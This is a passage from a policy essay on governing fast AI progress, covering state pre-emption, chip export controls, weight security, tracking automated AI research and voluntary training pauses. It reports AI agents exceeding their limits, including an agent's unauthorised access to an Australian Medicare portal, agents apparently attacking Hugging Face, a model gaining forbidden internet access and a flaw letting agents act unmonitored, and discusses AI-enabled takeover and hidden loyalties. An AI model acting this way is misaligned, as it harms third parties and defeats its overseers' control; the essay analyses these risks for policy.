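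Disclosure improves later rules only if a government is still allowed to write them. *Pre-emption* means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, and a *moratorium* bars states from regulating for a set period.

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The White House has also used political pressure. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill sponsored by Fiefia, which would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, passed a committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically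 opposed".

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. More than 200 state legislators objected, and one of them, Fiefia, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI." That is an exaggeration if transformative AI is a long way off, because companies would save some compliance costs and states could resume regulating in 2030. But if it arrives within a few years, a bar that began in 2027 would cover the whole transition.

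There is a good argument for a single federal law. States can't easily manage risks that cross their borders, and Fiefia himself wants the federal government to handle catastrophic ones. If Congress passed strong duties and enforced them, overriding weaker state laws would do little harm. But Congress could replace the state laws with a federal law that is weak or unenforced.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced ran that risk. It would permanently stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed the clause at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. General laws would survive, presumably including the kind California is using against OpenAI. But the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill does not make the ban on state laws depend on the federal duties, so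 the ban could remain even if a court struck down the duties.

Trahan has since changed course. On 19 November she released an outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and the full text is not yet public. The text will have to specify who decides whether a state law is more protective.

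This is a clear improvement for anyone who takes short timelines seriously, because a state could still tighten its rules if Congress reacted slowly. Two more sentences would make the bill safer. One would end the ban on state laws if a court struck down the federal duties. The other would keep existing state laws in force until those duties apply, so that developers don't have fewer obligations in the first year after enactment than they have now.

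## Restricting access and concentrating control

A policy's regret depends on what else a government could have done, so policymakers have to compare resilience with its main alternative, nonproliferation. Nonproliferation restricts access to AI through licences, export controls and limits on open release. Officials can impose some of these restrictions within days, a considerable advantage if transformative AI arrives soon. But restrictions can also do lasting damage, because they may give a few companies or officials power that nobody else can take back.

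### The case for nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) probably makes the best case for restricting access. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want governments to treat advanced AI somewhat like enriched uranium or dangerous pathogens and keep it from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Rival powers have cooperated to keep dangerous materials from terrorists before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the US helped contain the threat from Russia's unsecured uranium and chemical weapons, because neither country wanted terrorists to have them.

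Their programme has three parts:

- Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are. Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient, and inspectors would check that the chips are still there.
- Information security means protecting model weights from theft. Countries would also agree not to release the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.
- AI security means that developers screen requests and check who their customers are. A working virologist could get fuller access after an identity check, and lose it after misusing it.

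Much of this is easy to undo, since a company can relax its customer checks next month. It is also milder than critics of nonproliferation often assume. Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose government licensing of AI developers, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would instead have courts presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm. This would help victims win in court, but a company still couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic.

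The red line on virology is hard to define. IFP notes that current models already outperform human virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory protocols, so developers have already crossed the line if it refers to tests like that. The line could instead refer to what a novice can achieve in a real laboratory with the model's help, but testers need months for each trial of that kind.

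### Erosion and single points of failure

In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can enforce nonproliferation for long. Many organisations have published their complete code, data and training methods. A wealthy state can easily afford to train a leading model, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the price for everyone else. Malicious actors can ignore licensing rules.

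This objection is stronger against denying AI to states than against denying it to terrorists, who can't pay for a large training run. Falling costs will eventually help terrorists too, but a two-year delay matters a lot if the dangerous period comes within those two years.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about single points of failure. If a country's safety depends on outsiders not having a capability, one stolen file or a cheaper way to train models could undo the policy. The damage would be greater if the government had neglected other defences. Restriction also leaves fewer suppliers, so more products share the same model and its flaws.

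Restrictions also hinder outside research. A government could exempt vetted researchers, but then the government or the developer would decide who may look for problems, and might exclude its harshest critics. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it may be easier to monitor how people use closed models.

All this argues strongly against relying on restriction alone, but less strongly against a government that restricts access while also building defences. Hendrycks and his co-authors take the same approach to safeguards in general, wanting several layers because they expect each one to have holes.

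### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about AI's slow effect on jobs but thinks its unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" government action, such as stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan list three features of such action: it responds to anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal government processes, for example through an emergency declaration. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the more justification it needs.

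The table applies the marks to some measures from 2026. The classifications are approximate.

| Measure | Responds to anticipated harm | Restricts people not responsible | Bypasses normal processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing before release | Yes | Hardly | Partly, if a president sets it up by order |
| Chip export controls | Yes | Yes | No, Congress has authorised them |
| Amodei's proposed mandatory tests | Partly | Yes | No |
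| The suspension of Fable and Mythos in June | Yes | Yes | Largely |

Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing relatively mild and think that, done well, it could give defenders more time. They also call chip controls a modest intervention because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods, even though chip controls have two of the three marks. So the marks are a better guide to how much justification a measure needs than to how much harm it does.

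They use nuclear weapons to show how difficult serious enforcement is. Nuclear nonproliferation has required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck in AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think advanced chips are one, and this difference accounts for most of the practical disagreement.

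Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that society has already coped with a dangerous tool that anyone could download. *Fuzzers*, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a fuzzer usually leaves the attacker to turn a crash into a working attack, and the latest AI models can do that too. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful. For example, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

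### Whether restrictions would ever end

Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions on AI to grow. As more actors learn to build capable models, a government that wants to keep those models scarce has to control more, starting with open weights, then ordinary paid access, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Other powerful digital technologies will follow AI and raise the same questions. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore fear "a permanent expansion of government powers" over what people may build, publish and research, and they challenge supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. Hendrycks and his co-authors do name a limit for open weights, but a limit everyone accepts in 2026 may not hold after a disaster.

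The essay's own examples are mixed on whether such measures become permanent. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteed government access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations reversed most of this, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. By contrast, terrorist attacks with dynamite helped justify an expansion of government surveillance that society came to accept. The suspension of Fable and Mythos, which came after the essay, lasted less than three weeks.

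A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Congress let the US ban on many semi-automatic rifles expire in 2004, after ten years. The Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, had 16 surveillance provisions due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Expiry dates seem to work when a law has strong opponents, and much less well when legislators fear that voters will blame them for the next attack. AI restrictions would probably be closer to the Patriot Act.

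Legislators could make restrictions more likely to end when they should by reserving the power to renew them for themselves. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the commerce secretary could extend an emergency order by making a new finding. Legislators could also tie a restriction's expiry to its purpose. If the aim is to delay attackers' access to a capability, the restriction should lapse once open models have that capability, because from then on it mainly burdens defenders.

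Sunset clauses are less useful on short timelines. A three-year expiry date does not limit what officials do in the first two years, and by then a competitor may have gone bankrupt or a government may have used AI to entrench itself. Limits that apply from the first day, such as requirements to publish orders and hold court hearings quickly, matter more.

### Buterin's case for dispersed defence

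Resilience might still matter even if AI advances very fast. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) without disputing the scenario's dates, although his own timelines are longer. He points out that in *AI 2027* the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. In the darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030, when cancer and ageing can already be cured. Buterin thinks a world with such technology would also have much better protection against disease.

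Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could reduce transmission fourfold, immediate detection and quarantine threefold, and modest improvements to people's immune systems 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so these measures would bring the number down to between 0.7 and 1, and outbreaks would shrink or at least stop growing. But Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 times for the total, and at the low end each case would still cause more than one new case. The result therefore depends a lot on estimates that nobody has tested at scale.

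He is also optimistic about defending against hacking and persuasion. If good tools for finding bugs are widely available, developers can fix bugs before releasing software. People could run loyal AI on their own devices to warn them about manipulation. On a short timeline, it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and key programmers to have such help. Even imperfect defences might deter an AI from attacking if there were a good chance that the attack would partly fail.

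Buterin concludes that relying on one dominant actor, even a well-meaning one, is dangerous because nobody could resist if its AI turned out to be misaligned. He therefore wants to spread technology widely enough to maintain a balance of power. He would still like to slow down superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and he doesn't think releasing a frontier model openly justifies speeding up progress.

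One of the argument's two weak points is how soon defenses can be installed. Buterin writes that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and filters in buildings. That may be true late in the scenario, but the dangerous period could start earlier, when people still have to order and install the equipment.

The other is independence. Buterin's defence needs a second AI that is nearly as capable as the first and doesn't cooperate with it. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs design Consensus-1 together, so having two doesn't protect anyone. If misaligned AI systems also design the filters and sensors, they could leave gaps on purpose. A thousand companies using copies of one model, or models distilled from it, would not be very independent either. A government that wants dispersed defence should therefore consider how different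 the systems are as well as how many people can use them.

### Racing, coordination and several regulators

Having more developers also makes it harder to slow down. Suppose an agreement to pause a dangerous kind of research works only if every developer keeps it, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so. The agreement then has a 73% chance of holding with three developers and a 12% chance with 20. The real chances aren't independent, because one company breaking the agreement gives the others a reason to break it too, which probably makes things worse.

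*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha's paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, describes related evidence from climate research. In experiments where players had to contribute money to prevent a shared disaster, cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much was needed, even though they all preferred to cooperate. AI developers are in a similar position because nobody knows exactly which capability would be too dangerous. Mengesha also notes that Anthropic's proposals would let a company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without those safeguards.

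A clear lead might therefore make it easier to be cautious. IFP wants to extend the US lead partly so that American companies can move computing power from automated research to safety work. But a long lead only helps if something makes the leading company use it for caution, because the company could instead use it to get further ahead, which would give those behind more reason to hurry.

Few people on either side want a single winner. Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a US government project to build superintelligence first, because they expect China would see the facility by satellite and sabotage it, or worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, has since helped write another scenario in which, according to Lawfare, the US and China prevent a race by being extremely open with each other about their AI research. Two or three closely watched developers in different countries may be a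 reasonable compromise between a monopoly and many developers.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer several competing regulators to one, so that a single captured or mistaken agency can't decide everything. This is sensible if AI develops slowly, but in a crisis each agency may see only part of the problem and wait for the others to act. In the May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this kind of governance is hard to win support for in the US, where decades of accumulated procedures have weakened the federal government, and that this makes unilateral executive action tempting. On short timelines, several agencies could keep the power to investigate while one is clearly responsible for acting first in an emergency.

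### A private lead in automated research

The most serious risk of concentration is that someone might use it to seize power. IFP warns that a company whose automated research puts it far ahead of everyone else might gain great economic power, or a decisive advantage in hacking or persuasion. IFP calls this speculative, but companies have abused smaller advantages.

A company could start gaining power without an army by using its best model to find flaws in other organisations' systems, predict markets and plan political campaigns, while outsiders had only weaker models to detect what it was doing. Such a plan normally needs hundreds of skilled people, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. AI that obeyed a few executives would remove much of that check. A president or a security agency could do the same with a model that a company built for the government, and would also control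 police and soldiers.

Badly designed restrictions make this easier. If a government limits who may use a model but not what the developer does with it internally, only the developer keeps the capability. The more hopeful ending of *AI 2027* has a similar problem. The US president effectively shuts down trailing companies' projects and moves most of their computing power to the leader. This makes slowing down easier, but Buterin points out that people then depend on a single superintelligent mind staying aligned, with no clear way to reduce that dependence later.

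Restrictions can also be designed to reduce the danger. Rules can cover internal use, and outside evaluators can work inside the company with the same model its executives use. IFP recommends requiring companies to publish the principles they train their models to follow, and testing models for deliberately planted hidden behaviour. Such tests might reveal a model that secretly favours its owner, though nobody can yet detect this reliably.

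Publishing model weights and concentrating power are both nearly irreversible. It is hard to say which is more likely to end badly, but a policymaker who considers only the risk of publishing weights will restrict access too much. Supporters of open release can make the opposite mistake of considering only the risk of concentrated power.

### Chip exports

Chip export controls differ from most other restrictions because refusing is the reversible choice. A government that turns down a sale this year can approve it next year, but once the buyer has the chips, it can use them for years. Refusing therefore has option value, as long as officials learn something in the meantime.

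IFP reports that the US and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. But the US advantage in computing power that companies can use is only about tenfold, because the US has approved some chip sales to China, smugglers obtain other chips, foreign factories may make chips for Chinese front companies, and Chinese developers rent computing power abroad. According to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

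A simple formula shows roughly how much time such an advantage can buy. Suppose the leader has R times as much computing power as a follower, and better methods reduce the computing power needed for any given capability by a factor of g each year. If the follower gets those methods immediately, it reaches the leader's current level after

log R / log g years.

| Yearly efficiency gain | 10 times the computing power | 100 times the computing power |
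|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 24 months |
| 100 times | 6 months | 12 months |

IFP thinks the efficiency gain may be at least tenfold a year and puts the current US lead over China at about eight months. The formula gives a slightly longer lead, perhaps because it leaves out what Chinese developers learn from the outputs of US models. IFP estimates that tighter controls could add several months to the lead, stopping this copying could add about seven, and the lead could exceed two years in the best case. The estimate for copying comes from US industry, which has a stake in the result. If automated research makes methods improve much faster, the same chip advantage will give a lead of fewer months, though each month will cover more progress.

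The main counter-argument is that controls push rivals to innovate. DeepSeek trained one of its best-known models on chips whose connections Nvidia had slowed to comply with US rules, and its engineers found ways to work around the limit. Controls also give Chinese chipmakers customers they might otherwise lose to Nvidia. This is a good argument if transformative AI is a decade or more away, because by then China might have a chip industry that the US can't influence.

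The objection that chip controls push rivals to develop their own chips and more efficient methods is much weaker on short timelines. A new chip factory takes years to build and perfect, while a cancelled shipment reduces a rival's computing power immediately. Efficient methods spread faster, but when developers publish them, companies with more chips can use them too. IFP would also restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, especially the machines that print fine circuits with ultraviolet light, which would slow the growth of a rival industry. Chip controls therefore look more promising the sooner someone expects transformative AI, although they may also make it harder to negotiate with China about slowing down.

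Technology could make chip sales easier to reverse. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that chips could need regular electronic permission to keep working, much as an owner can disable a stolen iPhone. A chip could also estimate its location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. They don't claim these features would be perfect. A buyer would also have to trust the US not to switch off its data centres in an unrelated dispute. Another option is to rent out computing power, because a provider can quickly cut off a customer. But cutting off access can't undo training already done, as Kimi K3 shows.

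### Protecting model weights

Keeping weights secure is useful under almost any view of AI. It protects a developer's investment if AI is a normal technology, and it prevents a thief from obtaining a dangerous model if AI isn't. A company can also relax its security later, but it can't retrieve stolen weights.

People disagree about how much security is realistic. Hendrycks and his co-authors want developers to keep out terrorists and disloyal employees but consider it implausible to keep out a superpower. Defending against a superpower could take years, and companies would have to isolate their staff and would lose many foreign researchers, who often couldn't get a security clearance. IFP is more ambitious and wants the government to build a pilot data centre that could resist state hackers, at an estimated cost of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger version.

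On short timelines it makes sense to do both. Companies can restrict access to the weights within weeks, and the government can start the pilot now in case it needs somewhere safe for an especially dangerous model. But extreme secrecy also makes it easier for a few insiders to misuse the model, so outside inspectors need access even to the most secure facility.

### Using the months that restriction buys

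Restricting access and building resilience work better together, though people in the policy debate usually treat them as rivals. IFP expects restrictions on closed US models to reduce risk only temporarily. It predicted that Chinese organisations would be able to use a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left about four months to build defences. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restricting access may help in the short run.

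How much four extra months help defenders depends on what is slowing them down. Where a patch already exists and organisations install it at the pace Verizon measured, four more months reduce the number of vulnerable systems by almost 80%. But at their recent pace, the volunteers who maintain open-source software would clear only about a tenth of their November backlog in that time. Paying for more maintainers would therefore make the restriction more valuable.

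Conversely, Mengesha argues that where institutions can't learn from failures and coordinate a response, governments have to rely almost entirely on prevention, even though prevention can't remove all the risk. For example, if safeguards stop 99% of serious attacks and attackers make 100 independent attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Mengesha's argument is conceptual rather than empirical, but it fits the US government's response to Mythos. IFP thinks officials might not have needed to restrict the model if computer systems had been very secure and defenders could have patched them quickly.

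Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies say in advance what they would do in specific emergencies, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control. Each plan would specify the trigger, the action and the resources set aside for it, and a public body would check the plans for gaps and contradictions. A first version needs only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises, so a government could start one within months. Companies might file impressive plans that they can't or won't carry out, so the exercises would matter more than the plans themselves.

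## Changing course when the evidence changes

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend open releases and competition between developers only "for now", and they want policymakers to be ready to change course. A government that takes this advice is betting that it can switch in time. Switching takes five steps, and AI keeps improving during all of them. A signal of danger has to appear, someone outside the AI company has to see it, and people with influence have to believe it. An official then needs the authority to respond, and the response has to take effect.

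### How much progress fits into a delay

METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The table shows how much progress a company at that pace would make while a government responds, measured in months of progress at the earlier rate. The last column assumes that the extra speed doubles every five months, as the AI Futures Project assumes for software engineers. That is pessimistic for research as a whole, because writing software is only part of it.

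| Time from signal to effect | Pace stays at twice the old rate | Extra speed doubles every five months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months of progress | 7 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 43 months |

A three-month delay costs about the same in both columns, but a year's delay is far worse if research keeps accelerating.

How quickly a government has to switch also depends on the policy. Leading open models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months on most measures. If officials notice a dangerous ability when a company releases a closed model, they can probably stop comparable open releases in time if they act within three months, at least for developers within their reach. If they need a year, the weights of a comparable open model will already be public. Officials get less warning with automated research inside a company, because the danger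 may begin before the company releases anything.

### What the 2026 measures would reveal

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. IFP says the horizon doubles about every seven months, while Anthropic and AISI have put the recent figure closer to four. But METR is running out of tasks that are long enough. In May it put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. If the best model's horizon jumped from 16 hours to 100, METR's chart would hardly show it. Adding longer tasks is slow because someone has to find out how long they take people.

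Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen steadily. IFP notes that it showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend. The index would probably show a broad acceleration among released models within a few months, but it would show little if a company kept its best model for internal research.

Anthropic's automation index comes closer to measuring what governments need to know. Anthropic reports that Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February and 26% in August. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of work delegated to Claude doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 35% faster.

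Anthropic has also said that it found no sustained doubling of its pace. This doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's estimate, since METR's plausible range started at 1.3 times and a recent doubling may not yet be a sustained one. But a policy trigger that requires a sustained doubling is risky. If officials wait for six months of data to confirm that progress has doubled, AI will have advanced as much as it would have in a year at the old rate before they start to respond.

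In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on how to track the automation of AI research. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes indicators that give early warning from ones that confirm a change afterwards. Tests of what AI can do tend to give the earliest warning, because a company can't delegate work to a model before the model can do it. Hiring figures change late, because a company could stop relying on its junior engineers months before it stopped employing them.

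They rank research tasks roughly from easiest to hardest: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. Benchmarks existed for the first two, but they knew of none for the last two. This gap matters because AI can't fully automate research until it can come up with ideas and set strategy, and there may be little data on either ability until shortly before full automation. As a partial solution, they suggest tracking how quickly AI progresses from one kind of task to the next.

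Some evidence on whether AI can produce research ideas has appeared since. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%. This is a single project, reported by the company that built the models, so it doesn't prove much about research in general. But it suggests that AI's research ideas can be tested, and that governments should pay for independent tests.

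The gap between a company's internal and public models would probably be the most useful additional figure, and Toner and colleagues consider it fairly easy to collect. It would show when the public measures no longer reflected the frontier.

### How long Australia waited

A signal inside a company helps a government only if the company notices it and passes it on. On 18 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to an Australian portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises documents on what happened next, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

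| Date | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documented the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff saw the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it | 93 |

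Australia received no message for the first 84 of the 89 days before the portal went offline. OpenAI didn't know about the incident for most of that time either. It discovered the incident in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. It then took another four weeks to tell anyone, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

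Once the email arrived, Services Australia acted fairly quickly, given the intervening weekend. But OpenAI had used a mailbox meant for tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the minister responsible later said staff checked the mailbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. The agency classed the incident as low impact, and a briefing for the minister said it had no regulatory implications.

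The AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email, the day someone from the minister's office asked whether the agency had contacted the institute. The agency's security chief explained that his team had concentrated on verifying and containing the problem, which was sensible for a computer security incident. But nobody was responsible for asking what the incident implied about OpenAI's control over its agents, the more important question for AI policy.

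On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting such behaviour. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Cases that affect another organisation go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible. An unfixed weakness can justify some delay in publishing, but not in telling the victim privately. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

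The July attack on Hugging Face became public much sooner because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, within days, and OpenAI's technical report says OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If AI research accelerates inside a company, though, no outside victim would notice, so a government would have to hear about it from the company, an employee or an inspector.

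### Why experts read the same evidence differently

Even a government that receives the figures promptly may not know what to make of them. The participants in the CSET workshop included people from both the *AI 2027* and the normal-technology camps. Toner and colleagues found that they often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed:

- AI does more and more of the research, and each advance speeds up the next until people hardly contribute.
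- AI does more and more of the research, but further advances become so hard to find that progress levels off anyway.
- AI takes over some tasks, such as coding, and the tasks it can't do limit the overall pace.
- AI takes over existing tasks, but researchers keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work that only people can do.

Suppose Claude's share of Anthropic's research rises from 26% to 60%. Someone who expects an explosion will take the rise as a sign that it is coming, while someone who expects bottlenecks will reply that the remaining 40% is the hard part. Narayanan makes the second kind of argument in his response to Anthropic's chart, where he says that people will remain the bottleneck between delegated tasks.

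People can also explain away evidence that supports the sceptics. At the time of the workshop, AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, which some people took as a sign of limited general intelligence. Others blamed the software tools around the models and expected rapid improvement once those were fixed. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

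The participants also disagreed about what would happen outside the companies if AI did automate AI research. An AI system that is excellent at AI research might still need a lot of data to learn another job, or have to work by trial and error, as in much of biology. Automated research would then take time to affect the world, and governments could respond in the meantime. If AI learned new jobs from very little data, or could practise in simulations, the lag might be short. Governments could therefore better estimate how much time they have by measuring how much data new models need to learn an unfamiliar task.

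Evidence is still useful, but governments shouldn't wait for experts to agree before responding. It might be easier to agree in advance on what to do if a particular threshold is crossed. IFP suggests that concrete thresholds could allow the two camps to compromise, because part of their disagreement is about whether AI will ever cross them. Someone who is confident that AI research can't accelerate tenfold loses little by accepting a rule that applies only if it does. Sceptics could still reasonably worry about a badly chosen threshold, such as one based on delegated tasks, which AI could cross without becoming much more dangerous.

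### Preparing to regulate without regulating yet

Someone also needs the power to act on the evidence. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend heavily on the ability to regulate well later. They think transformative AI could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows which rules it will require, and that governments need years to build the necessary institutions.

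Most of their recommendations concern information and expertise. They want developers to report to the government, independent auditors to check those reports, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. They also recommend more government testing, better security at AI companies, and a reserve of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. Reporting needn't be burdensome. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required about five companies to each email the Commerce Department every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

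Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation, because even a 5% chance of improving so large a transition would justify the money. Their case for spending is convincing, but experts are much scarcer than money. Bullock (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its US counterpart. Even if the US passed a generous budget next year, building an experienced staff would take time. If AI research is fully automated during 2027, the reporting channels and the reserve of experts are the parts most likely to be ready.

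They also recommend rules that take effect only when a specified condition is met and definitions that an agency can update. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, shows why. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure excludes earlier experiments, so the comparison exaggerates the fall in cost. But the bill's threshold had the same weakness as the FRONTIER Act's threshold, which only Congress could lower.

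The proposal is weakest in the authority it gives officials. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers because governments could use them to entrench themselves or punish their opponents. They cite a contract dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to them to be abusing such powers against Anthropic. They acknowledge that an official might need the same powers in a real emergency.

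This is a reasonable fear, but on short timelines the omission could be harmful. A well-informed agency without the power to act would have to wait for Congress, which by their count passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. A narrow power like the one in the FRONTIER Act would be safer than a general one and, once enacted, much faster than a new law. Officials would still have to decide when to use the power, which a reader commenting on Bullock's article called the harder problem.

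### Pauses that companies chose

The pauses of 2026 show that AI companies can quickly stop some of their training when they want to. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic, which had disclosed incidents of its own, paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

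OpenAI reacted faster in September. On 20 September, one of its research models gained limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have, and within five days the company announced a broad pause for its most capable models. It tightened security and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed, and training resumed on 1 October.

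OpenAI could move quickly because it saw the incident, believed it, and had the authority and technical means to stop. But it also decided for itself what to pause and when to start again. It didn't announce until 23 October that training had resumed, so for three weeks the public may have thought the pause was still in force.

Independent checks were incomplete too. The Straits Times reports that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

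In these cases the companies were responding to visible failures of control. No company paused because its research had become too automated or its progress too fast. A company whose agents have just attacked another business has reason to stop, to fix the problem and protect its reputation. But if its automated research is going very well, it has an incentive to continue.

### The plan to pace automated research

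In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies wrote to the US government asking it to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They assumed that companies were close to full automation, that this would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow down was a good response. IFP finds empirical support for the first assumption but thinks the other two depend more on qualitative arguments. It also complains that "pacing" could mean almost anything.

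It proposes a conditional version, in which the government and companies would first work out which kinds of automated research are likely to create severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and researchers to other work, such as serving more customers, building new applications, or working on safety and society's defences. A company might, for example, look for weaknesses in its own safeguards using chips that had been running automated experiments.

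Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today, because only the riskiest research would slow down. The plan also fits well with resilience, since governments could set the thresholds higher once better defences allowed society to cope with faster progress.

The plan leaves the hardest decisions to guidelines that IFP wants CAISI to develop. These would specify the thresholds, how closely people must supervise automated research, and how companies would reallocate resources while staying commercially viable. IFP does not ask anyone to commit to following the guidelines. It thinks the main benefit would come from government and industry planning together for what to do after a sudden jump in capabilities.

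Planning is worth doing even if the details turn out to be wrong, but guidelines alone would not give anyone the authority to act. The thresholds would also have to use information that IFP doesn't want the law to force companies to publish, such as how much research AI conducts unsupervised. IFP's proposal that CAISI place staff inside frontier companies would partly solve this problem, because those staff could learn about major projects and internal models directly. A capable official there might learn within a day the information that Australia waited 84 days to receive.

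### Checking that others have slowed down

The US could probably enforce pacing at home without new technology, by threatening legal action, but Chinese developers might then catch up. If the American lead is about eight months, as IFP estimates, a pause of two or three months would use up a good part of it. A longer pause would need an agreement with China, and neither country would trust the other's word.

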